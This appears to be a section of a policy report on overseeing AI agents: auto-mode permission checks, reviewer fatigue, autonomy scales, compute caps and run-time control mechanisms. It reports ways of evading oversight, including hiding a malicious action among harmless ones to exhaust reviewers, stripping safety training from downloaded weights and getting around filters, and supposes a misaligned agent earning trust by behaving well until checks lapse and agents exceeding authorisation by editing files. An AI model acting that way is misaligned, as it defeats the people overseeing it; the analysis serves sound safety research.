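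In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but not which files or systems the agent could change. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The automated check did not cover 93 of the 253 actions, which was part of the problem. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without review, because users can normally reverse those edits. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Of the 160 actions it did review, the check missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

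Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually difficult cases. Their result also doesn't show that people would do better on the same requests. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a safety company that attacked it for two weeks, found that the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this was for deliberate attacks rather than ambiguous requests.

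Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, would like more independent confirmation.

### When more review makes an agent less safe

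If reviewers get tired, sending them more actions can let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a filter that gives each action a risk score and sends those above a set score to a person. The person's reliability r depends on the number of actions already reviewed, ℓ:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first 25 reviews, 60% of them after 45 reviews, and 20% from 65 reviews onwards.

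Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. If the filter sends too few to the reviewer, dangerous actions go ahead unseen. If it sends too many, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention. Safety therefore rises at first and then falls:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
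|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the filter sends 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the filter sends only 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

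These are simulations, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's decline but not its starting point, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, while the curve starts at 100%.

At the testers' rates, better filtering would help, but most of the dangerous commands would still go ahead. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous commands, and a filter sends a fresh reviewer 20 requests that include four of them. The reviewer would block about 0.7 of the commands on average. A reviewer who saw all five late in a long session would block an average of 0.25.

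A filter also needs some agreement about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles. It considered 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less.

### Keeping people able to intervene

Supervising agents can cause fatigue within a session, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it also wears down the skills it requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less prepared to take over when it fails.

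A programmer who stops writing code may become worse at spotting errors in an agent's code, even when well rested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers slow users down at important decisions and make it easier to see what the agent has done. Employers could rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice without AI. These measures take time, which reduces the savings that led companies to use agents.

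### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers would prohibit the top level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. It finds that greater autonomy can bring benefits, such as more help for users, but that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy.

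One five-step scale of autonomy is based on what the software lets a model decide. At the lower steps, developers decide which functions exist and can remove dangerous ones. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits set in advance, so it can create functions that nobody has considered. By this definition, an agent that asks its user many questions could still be fully autonomous if it can run unrestricted code between questions. A law against full autonomy would therefore have to specify which scale it uses.

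Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people involved, but those people had independent information and knew the decision was extremely serious. Someone approving an agent's sixtieth request of the day usually has neither advantage.

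Feng and colleagues see limited uses for level 5 agents, for instance in a sealed simulation or where a person's intervention would make the result worse. Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) hope that highly autonomous systems will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such systems too.

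### Letting an agent earn autonomy

A less absolute approach starts an agent at a low level of autonomy and relaxes the approval rules as it proves reliable. Experienced Claude Code users already do this informally. A company could do it more systematically by tracking the agent's record on each type of action and relaxing the rules for each type separately. For example, an agent could edit drafts unsupervised but still need approval to send them.

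An agent needs a long track record to show that it rarely makes serious errors. If it completes n independent actions without one, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 error-free actions, that upper limit is 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would make about 30 serious errors a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million actions without an error.

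The record's accuracy also depends on how many errors reviewers notice. If they notice 13.6% of serious errors, an agent that makes a serious error in 0.7% of its actions will appear to make one in only 0.1%. Companies would have to check a sample of actions much more carefully than users check ordinary requests. They would also have to rebuild at least part of the record when they changed the model or gave the agent new tools.

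An agent's past performance is weaker evidence that it can safely be given more autonomy if the agent is trying to gain it. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Such an agent could also behave well until people stopped checking.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would limit the damage from misplaced trust. Such actions made up 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample, so a person would review about 8 in every 1,000. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks entirely. But the software has to detect an irreversible action before it happens, and any it misses will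 go ahead without review.

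## How limits trade off and who can undo them

Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions takes time, and an operator may try to make up the time by letting the agent do more between approvals. Other limits have similar effects, because when a limit makes one way of getting a result slower or more expensive, people rely more on whatever it doesn't restrict.

Training and run-time compute can replace each other, as game-playing computers show. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount that IBM's Deep Blue examined more than 100 million chess positions per second, using hand-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned during training which moves looked promising, and it beat the best human players at Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer positions. A cap on positions per second would have severely weakened Deep Blue but hardly affected AlphaGo.

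### Adding training and run-time compute together

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest that policymakers count both kinds of compute in one measure:

score = a × log(training FLOP) + b × log(run-time FLOP)

The weights a and b determine how much each kind of compute counts. With base-10 logarithms, a tenfold increase in training compute adds a to the score, and a tenfold increase in run-time compute adds b. The researchers call the measure "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and don't give values for the weights.

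Suppose a is 1.4 and b is 1. These weights are illustrative, but they match the trade-off between training and run-time compute that Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated from benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Cutting training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the score by 1.4. Restoring the score takes 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much run-time compute. An average request would then take 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10¹⁵, or about a minute and a half on one A100 instead of four seconds.

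How much run-time compute is needed to make up for less training compute is uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, which used 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, not 25, and tokens are only a rough guide to FLOP because smaller models use less compute per token. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the run-time compute helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

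| Exchange rate | Run-time compute needed after a 10-fold training cut | After a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, high end | 10 times | 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 200 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 630 times |
| Ord, low end | 125 times | 16,000 times |

A smaller training run saves compute once, but every request then needs extra run-time compute. In the example, the smaller run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both models use the same compute per token, about 310 million requests, or roughly one day of OpenRouter's traffic, use up that saving. A company with many customers therefore has a strong reason to train more, while someone who needs answers to only a few hard questions can keep nearly all of the saving.

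Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the split between training a model and running it that minimizes total compute. With weights of 1.4 for training and 1 for running, a developer should use about 58% of the compute for training and 42% for running the model. If a cap keeps training below that share, the developer can recover performance by using more compute to run the model.

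Developers can also redesign the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best training choices change when developers take the run-time budget into account, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. A regulator who fixes one quantity may therefore change how developers build future models, and weights estimated from today's models may no longer fit.

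### Where the formula stops holding

Taken literally, the formula implies that any model can match any other if it runs for long enough. With the illustrative weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ by using about 16,000 times as much run-time compute. Ruiloba Portilla doubts this, because scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period studied. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise reports that the trade-off works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

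Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a skill at each step instead of 1%, about ten times as many steps can compensate. But if it never learned the skill, its chance is zero and extra steps don't help. Run-time compute also has a minimum, since a task that takes 50 separate steps cannot be finished in 40, however well trained the model is.

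The weights also vary between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller one gained more.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that generating more answers and choosing the best one beats further training when the task is easy enough and the scoring method is good, but that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Weights fitted to school mathematics could therefore be badly wrong for designing a pathogen. The formula is better suited to comparing similar models on similar tasks than to setting a legal cap.

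### Twenty ways to control a model at run time

Governments that want to limit run-time compute or its uses need a way to enforce the limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 run-time mechanisms: six that monitor what a model does, seven that verify the records and seven that enforce limits. It rates their readiness on the same scale Ansari used for chips, drawing mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026.

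| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Rate limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, and work may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
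| Speculative | Only the idea exists | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

Fifteen mechanisms have commercial foundations, but a regulator couldn't necessarily rely on them. Providers built most of them for purposes such as billing and preventing abuse. A company can charge customers based on its own usage records, but those records don't prove to an outsider that the company recorded everything.

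An engineer who had not seen Ansari's ratings graded seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The engineer agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.74 out of 1, or 0.53 if all disagreements count equally. With only seven mechanisms, a single changed rating would move the 0.74 figure by about 0.13.

Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of resources and four roles. Among the roles, the deployer runs the model for others and the fine-tuner modifies it. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against each kind of adversary.

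| Adversary's resources | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

No mechanism is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Secure hardware, signed records of tool calls, and rate limits offer partial protection, and the other seventeen mechanisms are inadequate. Ansari includes rate limits because a deployer needs a commercial platform to operate at scale. This rating seems too high for a state with its own data centres.

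Only one mechanism, reporting capability test results, counts as adequate against a well-funded fine-tuner. Ansari flags this rating for reconsideration because a dishonest fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model. The second rater checked none of the adversary ratings, so they are one researcher's judgement.

### When a run-time limit can replace a hardware limit

Twelve of the 20 run-time mechanisms have a usable counterpart in Ansari's hardware taxonomy. Nine of them do a similar job to their counterparts, but at different points. For example, a provider's rate limit corresponds to slowing chips remotely, and suspending a customer corresponds to an off-switch in the chip. The other three depend on the hardware. For instance, enforcing a rule that requests must stay within one country requires reliable evidence of where the chips are.

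Ansari's "conditional substitution principle" applies to the nine similar pairs. It holds that a run-time limit and its hardware counterpart give comparable coverage under two conditions:

- The activity that the regulator wants to limit happens mostly at the stage the limit covers.
- Developers can shift compute between training and running a model only to a limited extent.

Suppose a regulator relies on rate limits for customers' requests. If the dangerous activity is fine-tuning, the limits don't cover it, so the first condition fails. If a company can respond by training a better model that needs far fewer tokens per task, the second condition fails. In either case, Ansari puts more weight on hardware-based mechanisms, since training and running a model both need chips.

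The levelling-off that Ruiloba Portilla found gives the second condition some support. But a tenfold or hundredfold shift still seems possible and could make a limit ineffective. Nobody has tested the principle on a real regulatory system.

The two conditions also don't cover who controls the computer, which matters most for downloadable models. Ansari treats these models as a separate gap and looks to hardware controls to fill it.

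### One set of limits, four parties

Suppose a developer trains a model under a compute cap, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and offers it online with an output filter, token limits and tool permissions. The developer's chips also have a throttle, and an outside authority holds its key. The developer later licenses the model to a hosting company and finally publishes the weights. The table shows what happens to each limit.

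| Limit | Ordinary user | Hosting company | Holder of downloaded weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Cannot change it | Can train the model further | Can train the model further | Can exceed it unless outsiders check |
| Refusals learned in training | Can sometimes get around them | Can remove them | Can remove them | Can remove them |
| Output filter | Can sometimes get around it | Can switch it off | Can leave it out | Can switch it off |
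| Token and attempt limits | Can add accounts | Can change them | Can leave them out | Can change them |
| Tool permissions and action limits | Cannot change the provider's | Can change them | Sets new ones | Can change them |
| Chip throttle with an outside key | Cannot change it | Cannot easily change it | Can use other chips | Can use other chips |

An ordinary user faces the most limits but can pay the provider to raise some of them. According to Ansari, Anthropic's published limits start at 50 requests a minute and rise to 4,000, or 80 times as many, for customers in the highest standard tier.

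A hosting company can change the settings it controls, but not those that another company enforces. Google's cloud service scans for suspected child sexual abuse material in images sent to the Anthropic models it hosts, and Anthropic applies its own filters. A customer who got past one company's checks would still face the other's. Ansari considers cloud marketplaces the best-placed enforcers, with ten of the 20 mechanisms available to them as main tools. But a model on a private computer sends nothing through a marketplace, so all ten have no effect there.

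*Downloadable weights* remove most of the remaining limits. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of compute. Another group did the same to other models with about 100 training examples. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can detect the attack and cut off access. A developer cannot recall or repair a downloaded copy, and safety tests of the original are weak evidence of how safe a modified version is.

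Ansari separates controls that fine-tuning can remove from those it can't. Refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so fine-tuning can erase it. Permission checks in the scaffolding survive fine-tuning unless the fine-tuner also controls the scaffolding. A separate filter or account limit on a provider's servers also survives, as long as the modified model still runs there. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can change or remove all three kinds of control.

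Limits can still hold when the service receiving a request enforces them. A bank can refuse a transfer above $500 whether the request comes from a licensed agent, a modified model or a person. This makes limits on payments and on access to computer networks more durable than limits on answers. If a downloaded model gives someone instructions for a weapon, there may be no later digital step at which anyone can intervene.

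The developer is the hardest party to restrict, because it has the weights, the training software and usually the servers. It can also use a model internally before customers have access. Only five of Ansari's 20 mechanisms apply to the developer, and he rates all five inadequate against a developer with a state's resources. A limit the developer sets for itself lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. A firmer limit requires someone outside the company who can inspect its records or control its chips.

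### Setting several limits together

If people can shift effort between parameters, a regulator might try to limit their combination. The compute formula shows the danger of doing this with a single total. With weights of 1.4 and 1, these two systems both score 51.4:

| System | Training compute | Run-time compute per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 51.4 |
| B | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 51.4 |

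System A could become much more capable within seconds if its operator raised the run-time limit. Given B's run-time compute, A would score 52.8, the same as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP at A's original setting. B's operator can't increase B's training compute so quickly. The equal scores don't reflect this difference, so a regulator would need a separate ceiling on training compute as well as a cap on the total.

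Toh and Jain propose tiered access that doesn't rely on totals. The lowest tier, for education, would include models that anyone may download. The middle tier, for researchers and businesses, would require identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use systems in the top tier, through services that record their activity and can cut them off.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating determines the tier:

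tier = max(capability, autonomy, stakes, purpose and safety)

A modest model that can acquire computing resources and create new agents without approval might score 3 for autonomy and 1 for everything else. Its average of 1.5 looks harmless, but the highest score determines the tier, so the model belongs in the top one. A developer also can't lower a highly capable model's tier by declaring that it is for education.

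Taking the maximum rating still misses dangerous combinations, just as counting an email agent's permissions does. A system rated 2 on all four scales stays in the middle tier, although moderate capability, autonomy and stakes could together be as dangerous as a single 3. Multiplying the ratings wouldn't solve this because they are only ranks, whereas the loss bound for agents multiplies actual quantities, the number of actions and the loss per action. A regulator would have to identify dangerous combinations one by one, much as operators do with permissions.

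Using the maximum of the four ratings also produces false alarms. If each rating has an independent 10% chance of being too high, a system that belongs in the lowest tier has a 34% chance of being placed in a higher one (1 − 0.9⁴). Toh and Jain would let an independent body assign the tiers, and it could provisionally place a system one tier up until the developer supplied evidence that it was safe. A rating that was too high would then delay legitimate users, but no one can recall weights published under a rating that was too low.
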